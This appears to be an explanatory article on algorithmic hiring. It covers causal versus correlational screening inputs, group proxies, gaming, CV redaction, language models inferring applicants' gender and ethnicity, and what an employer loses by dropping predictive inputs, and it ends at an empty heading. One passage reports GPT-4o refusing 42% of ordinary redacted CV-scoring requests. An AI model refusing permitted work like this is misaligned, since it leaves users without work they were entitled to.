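# Causal and correlational inputs in algorithmic hiring: what an employer loses by ignoring signals that only predict

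## How a screening model uses causal and correlational inputs

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to score, rank or filter job applicants, usually before anyone reads the application. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that more than 90% of US employers use such software. The software uses facts about each applicant, such as schooling, past jobs, test answers or behaviour in a computer game, to estimate how well that person would do the job. Some of these inputs make people better at the work, while others are only more common among people who are good at it. Both kinds make the estimate more accurate, but an input that only predicts may be easy to fake, or may track race or sex. An employer who discards it for those reasons has less information to hire on.

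### Hiring as prediction

An employer can't know on the day of hiring how productive an applicant will be. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the job takes time to learn, training costs money, and the employer finds out only later how productive the new hire is. The employer can observe some facts about the applicant (Spence lists education, previous work, race, sex, and criminal and service records) and has some experience of how earlier hires with similar characteristics worked out. From these, the employer estimates how productive the applicant is likely to be. A screening model does the same with more data and explicit arithmetic.

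Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of one such system, run by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on game records from at least 50 people already doing the job and from random people in its own database. The model then gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and one below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. Since a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those again.

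That procedure scores how closely an applicant's play resembles the play of current staff. It does not measure productivity directly, so the score predicts performance only if the staff are good at their jobs and their way of playing is connected with their being good. Bommasani and colleagues did not test for that connection. Other employers choose other targets. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013) reported that Xerox, which was then screening call-centre applicants with software from the start-up Evolv, wanted people who would stay and judged performance by measures such as complaints resolved and time spent on each call.

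Economists simplify the problem by supposing that applicants come in two types. High types are more productive than low types. Type means how productive a worker is apart from anything they have acquired to win the job, and the employer cannot observe it when hiring. Suppose a high type is worth H to the employer and a low type L, with the wage w somewhere between. If the model puts the probability that an applicant is a high type at p, the applicant's expected worth is pH + (1 − p)L. Hiring pays when that exceeds w, which rearranges to

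p > (w − L) / (H − L).

The right-hand side is the cut-off. With H = 2, L = 1 and a wage of 1.5, the employer should hire anyone whose probability is above 0.5. At a wage of 1.8, the cut-off rises to 0.8. The pymetrics threshold of 0.5 is not derived this way, because it applies to a candidate's resemblance to current staff rather than the probability of being a high type.

Any cut-off produces two kinds of error. The employer can hire a low type and lose w − L, or reject a high type and forgo H − w. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the employer needs a score that separates the types better, and the basic case for using every predictive input is that it adds the information such a score requires.

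Rejecting a good applicant is also harder to notice than hiring a bad one, because the rejected applicant leaves no performance record. During its pilot of Evolv's test, Xerox still hired some people against the software's advice. Its vice president for recruiting told MIT Technology Review that the company later stopped looking at the résumés of anyone who scored "red". After that, Xerox could not learn how such applicants would have performed.

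### Causal and correlational features

*Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics* (Wang, 2024), a dissertation whose first chapter is joint work with Yan Huang, Stefanus Jasin and Param Vir Singh, distinguishes causal from correlational features. A causal feature affects a worker's productivity. A correlational feature does not, but it is more common among high types than low types. *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2022), a summary of the same research, gives relevant education or training as an example of a causal feature and wearing glasses as an example of a correlational one. If high types wear glasses more often, then glasses are evidence about an applicant, even though giving glasses to all staff would not raise output, except perhaps among those who are short-sighted.

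An employer might care about glasses because they can help predict which applicants are high types. Suppose a group of applicants have all completed the same training course, and half of them are high types. If 60% of the high types and 40% of the low types wear glasses, then 60% of the applicants with glasses are high types, compared with 40% of those without. An employer who looks only at the training has no basis for choosing between these applicants, but one who also looks at glasses can separate those above a cut-off of 0.5 from those below it.

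Evolv analysed data on more than 30,000 employees and found that people who had installed a new web browser, such as Chrome, tended to perform better and stayed in their jobs 15% longer, according to City A.M.'s *Are algorithms the future of hiring?* Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015) describes a similar pattern among about 50,000 people who had taken an online job assessment from the software company Cornerstone OnDemand. The browser presumably reflects something about the person, perhaps initiative or ease with computers. It is hard to believe that the browser on an applicant's home computer affects how they later handle a customer's complaint.

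As Wang notes, designers of machine-learning models aim mainly for accuracy, so the usual training procedure produces an all-features rule, a screening rule that uses every available input that improves prediction, whether or not the input is causal. The alternative is a causal-only rule, which uses only causal features. Somebody who knows the job has to decide which features those are, because causal and non-causal correlations look the same in the data.

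The value of correlational features depends on how well the causal ones already distinguish high types from low types. If training is much easier for high types, only they will complete it, and the employer can tell the two apart from the training record alone. If the difference is modest, many low types will complete it too. In Wang's chapter, the demand for correlational features arises in this second case.

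### Two meanings of "proxy"

In debates about hiring algorithms, the word "proxy" has two meanings. In personnel economics a proxy usually stands in for productivity or another quality that is hard to observe. In Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, for example, the economist Mitch Hoffman uses how long workers stay at a firm as a proxy for their quality. Employers want proxies of this kind. Discrimination law is concerned with "group proxies", which stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", meaning the state's employment discrimination statute. Those rules took effect on October 1, 2025, according to Fox Rothschild's *Employment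 discrimination using AI is still discrimination* (2025).

An input can be a proxy for a protected trait without predicting job performance, or the reverse. A first name like Jamal carries information about race but none about how well its owner will do the job. Browser choice predicts performance without being a proxy for race, sex or age, provided that people in different groups install new browsers at similar rates, which an employer would have to check. The last digit of a phone number carries no information about either performance or protected traits, and a model with enough data will give it no weight.

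The pymetrics games may be an example of both at once. The vendor treats play as a sign of future performance. The game records contain no name, race or sex, but the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. One game measures tolerance for risk by having people inflate balloons. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, relays a friend's remark that risk aversion looks different in someone at the poverty line than in someone who has never missed a meal. Bana guesses that some behaviours in the games act as proxies for race, but makes clear that this is only a guess because the study has no causal evidence on the point.

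Causal features can be group proxies too. Years of relevant experience may well make a person better at a job, but they also rise with age. So an employer cannot rid a model of group proxies just by limiting it to causal features.

A screening model can also mislead an employer when its training data record past favour rather than past performance. OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination?* describes a résumé tool for which the two best predictors of success were being named Jared and having played lacrosse. If managers had always promoted such people, a model could predict their success quite accurately without identifying who did good work. The employer could then mistake a signal that only tracks group membership for one that tracks productivity.

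### Signals, gaming and improvement

Applicants can change some of these inputs and have an incentive to do so. Spence called the alterable ones, like education, signals, and the unalterable ones, like race and age, indices. His best-known example shows how a signal can stay informative even though anyone may acquire it. Low-type workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-type workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a low type 1 and a high type half as much, in money, time and aggravation. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. A low type who gets the credential nets 2 − y*, which is worse than 1 whenever y* is above 1. A high type nets 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 as long as y* is below 2. If y* is 1.5, high types therefore get the credential and low types don't, an outcome economists call separating. If education cost everyone the same,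 all applicants would make the same choice, which is called pooling, and the employer would learn nothing from the credential.

Education in this example raises nobody's productivity, so by Wang's test it is a correlational feature, though a perfectly reliable one. In the chapter's model, education-like features do raise productivity and count as causal. The same diploma can therefore be causal or correlational, depending on whether the course made the person who took it more productive. The example also shows that whether an input contributes to the work is a separate question from whether low types can easily copy it. Glasses don't contribute to the work, and low types can easily copy them, since a pair with plain lenses costs a low type no more than a high type.

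When applicants try to raise their scores, the employer should distinguish gaming from improvement. Gaming means changing an input to get a better score without becoming more productive, while improvement means changing an input in a way that also raises productivity. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company whose model rewards contributions to open-source projects, which are programs whose code anyone may read and add to. Applicants hear of this and contribute more. Writing that code may make them better engineers, in which case they have improved. But it may be that skilled engineers simply tend to contribute more, in which case the extra contributions raise the score without raising skill.

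Miller and colleagues turn this into a measurement. For a screening rule f and true quality Y,

I(f) = (average Y after applicants have adapted to f) − (average Y before).

Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming if it is zero or negative. Which one it encourages depends on both the rule and how hard it is for applicants to change their inputs, so the list of inputs is not enough to tell. For instance, a score on a coding test does not give anyone skill. But if practising is an easier way to get a high score than obtaining the answers, a rule that uses only the test score will still produce better programmers. Miller and colleagues work through a mathematical version of this case. They also prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering which variables cause which, so an employer who has only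 correlations cannot reliably design one.

### Keep, restrict or drop

Keeping a correlational input in a screening model helps an employer reject fewer strong applicants and hire fewer weak ones, at least as long as applicants resemble those in the training data and do not change their behavior in response. The employer is betting that weak applicants will not learn to copy the input and that the correlation will hold for the next set of applicants, who may live elsewhere or want a different job. If the input is also a proxy for group membership, keeping it can lower that group's chances and invite a disparate-impact claim, which alleges that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient job-related justification.

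Dropping the correlational input removes those risks, but the employer also loses whatever information it added to the other inputs. That loss may be large, or zero if the causal features already separate the types. The employer may even gain, because in Wang's model high types who can rely on a correlational advantage train less, and losing that advantage can lead them to train more.

An employer can restrict the input by keeping it secret, giving it less weight, or using it only to advance applicants whom the other inputs would reject. Each option keeps some of the information and some of the risk. Secrecy also prevents rejected applicants from knowing what to work on.

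Hiring a low type hurts the employer, but rejecting a high type also hurts the applicant, who loses a job and possibly more than one. Forty-two of the pymetrics models screened applicants for several companies at once, so a single misleading input could keep the same person from being hired at any of those companies.

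## Sorting the inputs by why they predict performance

Whether an employer should keep an input depends a good deal on why it predicts performance. Relevant training and wearing glasses could correlate equally with performance in last year's data, but the correlation with glasses is much more likely to break down. An employer who knows why an input predicts performance can make a sensible guess about when it will stop doing so.

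### Changing one thing at a time

Sorting the inputs starts with defining each input and outcome exactly. "Education" is too vague as an input because it could mean taking a bookkeeping course or holding the certificate. "Performance" is too vague as an outcome because some inputs affect how long people stay without affecting how well they work. Xerox, for example, wanted call-centre staff who would stay.

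The next test is whether the same applicant, with the same ability, upbringing and friends, would perform differently if only the input changed. Someone who takes the bookkeeping course will probably keep better books, but installing a new browser would probably change nothing. Wang's distinction between causal and correlational features, which goes back to *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), rests on this test.

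Whether a feature makes people better at the work is easy to confuse with how heavily the model weighs it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that anyone with access to a screening algorithm can ask how its decision on a candidate would have changed if one feature had been different. The answer takes seconds to get, but it shows only the feature's weight in the model.

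The last step is to write down four things (the input, the applicant's ability, their performance and their background) and draw an arrow wherever changing one would change another. Background here covers where people grew up, whom they know and which groups they belong to. Software that tries to infer the arrows from data alone is unreliable, so this too takes someone who knows the job. An input can predict performance for five reasons:

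- Input → performance. The input raises productivity, as forklift training does in a warehouse.
- Input ← ability → performance. The input measures a trait that raises productivity. Cognitive tests belong here, and so do work samples, in which applicants do a small piece of the job.
- Input ← background → performance. The input and productivity share a cause. People from one neighbourhood may do well because its schools are good, and people who know current staff may have had the same teachers.
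- Past performance → input. The input is a consequence of earlier work, like a sales award or a dismissal. It predicts because whatever made someone good at the last job usually comes with them to the next.
- No arrow between the input and performance, and no shared cause. The correlation is an accident of the sample, or the outcome measure is biased, so that managers' ratings favour people with the input however they work.

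An accident of the sample can look like a strong predictor. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that sorts CVs for a Dutch academic job site, using 300 CVs that a language model had written in four tiers of quality. Ranking those CVs by number of characters put all 75 from the strongest tier at the top, because the language model had written longer CVs for better candidates, though nobody had asked it to. The shortest CV in the top tier had 5,263 characters, and the longest in any other tier had 5,243. A check for near-duplicate text had not caught the pattern. They advise ranking the data by two or three crude features, such as length, before trusting it.

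Most inputs predict performance for several reasons, so the employer needs a rough idea of how much each reason contributes. Suppose claims staff who graduated from a course settle 50 claims a day and those who didn't settle 40, but among people with the same aptitude score and similar schooling, the figures are 46 and 42. Then about four claims of the ten-claim gap seem to be the effect of the course, and the other six seem to reflect differences in who takes it. This estimate will be wrong if the two groups also differ in ways that affect performance and that the employer hasn't matched on.

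### Six common inputs

The table applies the procedure to six inputs that employers often have. The answers are judgements about a typical office or service job and could differ for a particular job.

| Input | Why it may predict performance | Would changing it alone change performance? | Where experts would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant degree | Courses teach skills the job uses. Finishing them also takes ability, persistence and money. | Yes for the courses, no for the diploma. | How much of graduates' advantage comes from learning and how much from who enrols. |
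| Work-sample score | It measures skill at a piece of the job. | No. Re-marking the test makes nobody better at the work. | Whether the sample covers enough of the job, and whether it rewards familiarity with particular tools. |
| Employment gap | Skills may fade. The gap may also follow a dismissal, an illness, a birth or a recession. | Perhaps, where tools and rules change quickly. | Whether people lose much skill in a year away, or employers only suspect that they do. |
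| Commuting distance | A long journey may cause lateness and resignations. Distance also reflects what housing people can afford. | Probably for how long they stay, probably not for how well they work. | Whether an employer can separate the journey from the neighbourhood. |
| Referral by current staff | The referrer may have seen the applicant work, or may help them settle in. Friends also tend to share a background. | A little, if the referrer coaches the new hire. | Whether referrers pass on knowledge of ability or only access to the job. |
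| Credit record | It follows from past income, illness and spending. It may measure reliability. | Rarely, though money worries could distract someone or tempt them to steal. | Whether repaying debts shows reliability or wealth. |

Whether commuting distance counts as a causal input depends on the outcome the employer cares about. A long commute could plausibly lead someone to resign, but there is almost no plausible way for it to affect customer service. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) presents a causal diagram of the fields of a CV, with education and experience on the job-relevant path and name and address on the "redlining" path, a term that recalls the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods. The address in the study is only a US state, and Yu and colleagues accept that the fields could be divided differently. An employer trying to reduce resignations could reasonably put commuting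 distance on the job-relevant path and keep the postcode on the redlining path.

Their diagram also gives a way to measure how a screening model uses each path. They generated 60,884 CVs from US population statistics for five occupations and had language and vision models score them. They then split the effect of an applicant's gender or race on the score:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

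In 53 of 120 test cases, qualifications and proxies both contributed. In six others, the direct effect and the effect through the CV fields had opposite signs and cancelled out, so comparing average scores would not have revealed a problem. However, the analysis measures effects on the model's score, not on job performance. It assumes that education and experience matter for the job, which the employer has to establish.

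### The ability-test problem

A strict causal-only rule would exclude cognitive test scores, because the score itself doesn't affect job performance. If a clerk mistakenly adds ten points to an applicant's score, the applicant becomes no better at the job. The rule would exclude work samples, interview ratings, references and school grades for the same reason. An employer following it would count a mediocre training course, because training can improve performance, but would ignore having watched the applicant do the job well.

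Taken literally, a rule that allows only inputs that cause performance excludes training too. The model receives a database record of a course, and editing that record doesn't train anyone. To keep training as an input, the employer has to ask whether the training itself raises performance, not whether the record does. But by that standard the ability test also passes, because its score records ability, and ability raises performance.

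Rewarding training encourages improvement, because people can get training, whereas in the simple models nobody can change their type. A defender of the strict rule could point to this real advantage, but it doesn't make the test any less informative. Gaming is also a weak objection to using the test. Wang and colleagues note that gaming won't happen if an input is very hard to change, and will favour high types if they can change it more easily. A supervised ability test fits that description far better than glasses do.

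The looser standard admits an input if it raises productivity or measures a trait that does. Cognitive tests, work samples and coding tests all qualify, but so does nearly any other input once someone proposes a trait that it measures. A new browser could be said to measure initiative, a credit record to measure conscientiousness, and glasses to measure hours spent reading. In a causal diagram, the arrow from initiative to a browser looks the same as the arrow from ability to a test score.

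To stop this, the employer should name the trait before looking at the correlations and show that the job uses it. There is also a statistical condition: among people with the same amount of the trait, the average value of the input should not depend on their group, or

E[input | trait, group] = E[input | trait].

The browser can fail this even if it measures initiative. Suppose 60% of enterprising applicants who own a computer have installed a new browser, while those who rely on a library's computer can't install anything. If 90% of enterprising applicants in one group and 60% in another own a computer, then 54% of the first and 36% of the second have the browser. A work sample can fail in the same way if it runs on software that only some applicants have used.

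An employer may be able to correct an input that fails instead of dropping it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants need letters from teachers, some of whom write weaker letters for students of one race. An algorithm with data on race can detect that those students earn better grades than their letters suggest and adjust for it. To do the same, an employer would need an outcome measure without the same bias, and discrimination law may forbid the correction.

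None of these conditions specifies how much of an input has to come from the trait. Inputs close to the job are safer, because fewer other things can influence them. Wealth or upbringing can hardly affect a typist's score on a typing test except through typing skill. But they can easily affect a credit record without affecting the trait it is meant to measure, and an employment gap doesn't measure any one trait. Cognitive tests lie somewhere in between, and reasonable people will still disagree about them.

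### When there is no column to delete

The inputs discussed so far are columns in a table, which an employer can inspect and delete. A CV is free text, which screening tools commonly convert into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole document. The Dutch tool turns each CV into 384 numbers. None of them stands for a degree or an employment gap, and it makes no sense to ask whether changing the 217th number alone would change how someone works. Video is even harder to sort, because one recording contains an applicant's answers along with their accent, face and living room. If a language model reads the CV directly, the employer has no list of inputs to sort.

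The employer can redact a CV by deleting words before the model receives it. But a model can infer the deleted information from what remains, even when each remaining clue is weak. Suppose half the applicants are women, and a certain hobby appears on 60% of women's CVs and 40% of men's. The odds that an applicant with that hobby is a woman are 1.5 to 1. If a CV with no name or pronouns contains five such clues that all point to a woman and are independent of one another within each sex, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

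*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested how well a simple model could predict an applicant's gender from embeddings of 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Each application included a CV, essays, transcripts and letters. Given random pairs of applications, one from a man and one from a woman, the model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers obscured names, pronouns, titles, words like "daughter", and gendered jobs and clubs, the figure dropped to 81.3%.

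Letters of recommendation also reveal gender, though to a lesser extent. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that models could identify the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy from letters for a medical residency programme, even after the researchers had replaced every name and pronoun with a female one. Accuracy was still 60% after they masked the words that most strongly indicated gender.

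Applicants who use a chatbot to write their CV may reveal their gender without knowing it. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names and had language models write the CVs. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A basic classifier that weighed only individual words could still recover the gender of the name in 82.5% of CVs by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% by the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist that few recruiters would think to redact. The models used it more often for women. Unlike gender, whether the name was German or Turkish was nearly impossible to recover from the CVs.

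A CV can reveal a candidate's ethnicity even without a name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 nameless CVs written for jobs in Singapore, with 40 versions of each that varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to be typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. The models tested identified ethnicity almost perfectly, and one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, needed only the languages. Gender took more clues. The score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 once activities were added and 0.98 with everything.

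Deleting the list of languages from a CV may not hide the applicant's ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney. All the CVs listed English as the only language, and they differed only in a few sentences about community work and interests. The models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues, the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69% depending on the model. An employer could also delete the sentences about community work and interests, but would lose any information they contain about the applicant's skills.

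### Does redaction change the decision?

A model may be able to infer an applicant's background without using it to score them. Chen and Xiao found that the scores for minority and Anglo versions of the same CV differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 on average. They also showed that an audit can produce a misleading gap by forcing models to choose between two equivalent CVs. One such comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties. However, all the candidates met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted everyone, so the test could show little about applicants near a cut-off.

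Tan and colleagues allowed ties and still found differences. Across 18 models, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged six to seven percentage points, with Chinese and Caucasian men generally doing best. Some of the clues to a candidate's group might be relevant to a job, such as a robotics club for an engineer. But when candidates differed only in the languages they listed, which no job required, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested.

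College names can have a similar effect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised CVs, stating that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The line affected decisions, and whenever a racial gap appeared, the models they tested favoured Black candidates. Prestige could explain part of the gap, but it shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representations of race, which they had located using unrelated data.

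The effect of removing names in an experiment depends on what else differs between the CVs. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 Japanese-style CVs under 12 pairs of male and female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender made no significant difference, while replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole gap. This was inevitable because the two versions differed only in the name, so redaction made them identical. The result shows that names affected the scores, but not that a real CV is neutral without one. Redaction also had a practical drawback, as GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted requests.

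Removing the name does less to close the gap between men and women when the wording of their CVs also differs. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, to estimate a salary. Male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and recruiter, by 1% to 2.8%. On 300 of the CVs, the researchers separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, so deleting them would have left the rest. The remainder may be smaller on real CVs, because the researchers chose stereotyped wording.

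Names had little effect on the Dutch tool's scores to begin with. Mohammadi and colleagues found that swapping them moved a score by about 0.6 points out of 100, much like changing the phone number. Hiding affiliations moved it about twice as much, but the tool deliberately keeps them because they help identify relevant candidates. The audit also found that redaction had failed entirely on names with a middle initial and, even after a repair, missed 3.4% of surnames.

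Including a photo can undermine the redaction of gender and race from a CV. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect of gender or race in 49 of 80 cases where the CV stated neither and had no photo. They conclude that models infer the trait and use it. However, their method merges variables with many categories, so part of the measured effect could come from details in the names that were lost in the merging. Adding a photo made the direct effect noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons.

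Redaction can also shift everyone's scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models rated CVs lower when they included names, while others rated them higher. An employer who starts redacting should therefore recheck the cut-off and avoid ranking redacted CVs against unredacted ones.

### Putting the columns back

An employer can convert the unstructured text of a CV into separate inputs. Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to list 396 things worth knowing about an applicant, such as coursework, grades and work experience. A language model scored every application on each item, and a simple model made predictions from those scores alone. Gender was much harder to recover from the scores (61.7%) than from the redacted documents (81.3%). An employer can also put each item through the sorting procedure and drop it if it fails.

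Making the list takes a lot of expert time, and the method doesn't address items that belong on the list but are more common in one group. The language model that fills in the scores could also add its own biases. There is less room for bias in an item like "years of managing staff", which someone can check against the CV, than in one like "shows leadership".

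## Calculating the loss when applicants do not react

The loss from dropping a correlational input from a screening model is how much worse the employer's hiring would be without it. This is easiest to calculate when applicants don't change their behaviour in response to the model, so the input stays as common among high types and among low types as it was in the training data. Then dropping the input can never improve hiring if the employer uses it properly, but it often makes hiring only slightly worse because the other inputs already contain most of the same information.

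### Why extra information can't hurt

An employer with an extra input can still use any rule it could have used before, because it can ignore the input. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) gives this as the reason more information can't hurt someone who decides alone. The best all-features rule is therefore at least as good as the best causal-only rule.

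David Blackwell proved a more general result about when one source of information is better than another. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls source A more informative than source B if a decision-maker with A can match any average losses achievable with B, a definition taken from three earlier mathematicians. Blackwell showed that A is more informative whenever someone could produce B's data by adding noise to A's. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the modern version of the theorem, in which the reverse also holds. If B is not a noisy version of A, there are prior beliefs and losses from error under which a decision-maker would do better with B.

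Deleting a column from the applicant data is an extreme form of adding noise, so the full data are at least as informative as the remaining data, whatever the wage and the cost of a bad hire.

The result assumes that the employer knows how strongly each input predicts productivity and draws the right conclusion from it. It leaves out the cost of collecting the input and any effects on the applicants. It also assumes that nobody else responds to what the employer knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that when other people do respond, a decision-maker can prefer less information. Applicants respond in this way when they copy a feature because employers reward it.

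### A firm with two types of applicant

Suppose a firm pays a wage of 1. Half of its applicants are high types, worth 1.5, and half are low types, worth 0. The cut-off is (1 − 0) / (1.5 − 0), so hiring pays only if an applicant's chance of being a high type is above two thirds. Without information about individual applicants, the firm puts that chance at 50%. The average applicant is worth 0.75, less than the wage, so the firm hires nobody and earns nothing.

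Now suppose the firm can observe a correlational feature that 80% of high types and 20% of low types have. Of every 100 applicants, 40 high types and 10 low types have the feature, so an applicant with it has an 80% chance of being a high type. The firm hires all 50, gaining 0.5 on each high type and losing 1 on each low type, for a profit of 20 − 10 = 10, or 0.10 per applicant. It would lose this entire profit if it dropped the feature. A perfect test would earn 0.25 per applicant, so the feature is worth 40% as much.

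A feature is valuable only if it changes whom the firm hires. The glasses in the earlier example would raise the chance only from 50% to 60%, which is still below two thirds, so this firm would hire nobody whether or not it considered them. Applicants with the stronger feature are worth 1.2 on average, and those without it are worth 0.3. The feature therefore has no value at a wage above 1.2, where the firm hires nobody either way, or below 0.3, where it hires everybody. It is most valuable at a wage of 0.75, where the firm would otherwise be indifferent between hiring everyone and hiring no one.

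The feature is also worth less if the firm already has another good input. Suppose 80% of high types and 20% of low types pass a work sample, and that passing is unrelated to the feature among applicants of the same type. The work sample alone earns the firm 0.10 per applicant. With both inputs, the firm hires only applicants who pass and have the feature, because an applicant with just one of the two has a 50% chance of being a high type, which is too low for hiring to be profitable. Out of every 100 applicants, the firm hires 32 high types and 2 low types, for a profit of 0.14 per applicant. Dropping the feature now lowers profit by 0.04 per applicant instead of 0.10, although the feature predicts type as well as before.

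Blackwell's ordering often can't determine which of two inputs to keep. Suppose half of the high types and none of the low types hold one certificate, while all of the high types and half of the low types hold another. At a wage of 1, the rarer certificate earns the firm 0.125 per applicant and the more common one earns nothing. At a wage of 0.5, the more common one earns more, 0.375 compared with 0.25. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible states, such as high and low type, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, which here are hiring a low type and rejecting a high type. Hiring only holders of the rarer certificate avoids the first error and hiring only holders of the more common one avoids the second, so neither certificate is better on both.

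The firm can lose money on a feature if it overestimates how much the feature reveals. If the firm believes the 80% and 20% figures but the true ones are 60% and 40%, it hires 30 high types and 20 low types out of every 100 applicants. It gains 15 from the high types and loses 20 on the low types, so it would have done better to hire nobody. Whitmeyer (2023) works through a similar case in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, in which someone overreacts to a weak signal and ends up worse off than with no signal.

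Underreacting to evidence is safer than overreacting because, as Whitmeyer explains, people who move their estimate only part of the way the evidence warrants never do worse than they would with no information. They can still do worse with a detailed signal than with a simple one, because they fail to act on moderately good news. An employer unsure how strong a correlation is should therefore lean towards giving it too little weight.

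### Two inputs on a continuous scale

Most screening models rank applicants by a score instead of sorting them into two types. The usual measure of a score's accuracy is its validity, the correlation between the score and later job performance. A validity of 0 means the score is useless for prediction, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

If an employer adds two standardised inputs together with weights w₁ and w₂, the validity of the total is

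(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r₁₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the validities of the two inputs and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. This is the two-input case of a formula that *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* gives for any number of inputs. With the best possible weights, the joint validity R becomes

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)].

Suppose a causal input has a validity of 0.40, a correlational input has a validity of 0.30, and the correlation between them is 0.20. Then R² = (0.16 + 0.09 − 0.048) / 0.96 = 0.210, and R is 0.459. Dropping the correlational input reduces validity from 0.459 to 0.400.

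The Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula, which *Continuous and monetary utility* explains, converts validity into money. Compared with hiring at random,

gain per hire per year = validity × SD × z − cost of assessment per hire.

SD is the standard deviation of the yearly value of employees' work, or roughly the difference in that value between an employee who is better than about 84% of colleagues and an average one. The variable z is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant's score. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top 20%, z is 1.40.

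With an SD of $20,000, the employer gains about $12,840 per hire per year using both inputs and $11,200 using only the causal one, before assessment costs. The correlational input therefore adds about $1,640 per hire per year. The table shows how this amount changes with the correlation between the inputs, while their separate validities stay at 0.40 and 0.30.

| Correlation between the inputs | Joint validity | Yearly loss per hire from dropping the correlational input |
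|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | $2,800 |
| 0.20 | 0.459 | $1,640 |
| 0.40 | 0.428 | $790 |
| 0.60 | 0.407 | $200 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | $0 |
| 0.80 | 0.401 | $40 |

The loss disappears at 0.75 because 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, so the overlap with the causal input accounts for all of the correlational input's validity. At 0.80 the best weight on the correlational input is slightly negative, so applicants score lower for having something that good workers tend to have. Few employers would think a gain of $40 a year justifies having to explain that penalty to a rejected applicant.

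These figures assume the employer uses the best weights for the two inputs. If it weights them equally, joint validity is 0.452 when the inputs correlate at 0.20, nearly as high as with the best weights. When they correlate at 0.80, equal weights give a validity of only 0.369, and the employer would gain about $870 per hire per year by dropping the correlational input.

The loss also depends on how selective the employer is. At a correlation of 0.20, dropping the input costs about $940 per hire if the employer takes the top half of applicants and $2,420 if it takes the top 5%. An input that costs $50 per applicant to collect costs $250 per hire if the employer hires one applicant in five. That is easily worth paying to avoid a yearly loss of $1,640, but probably not to avoid one of $40.

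The dollar figures are only as accurate as the estimate of the SD, which is hard to measure in most jobs. If the true SD is $10,000, every loss is half the amount shown in the table. The formula also assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the score and that the best applicants accept their offers.

### What validities are realistic?

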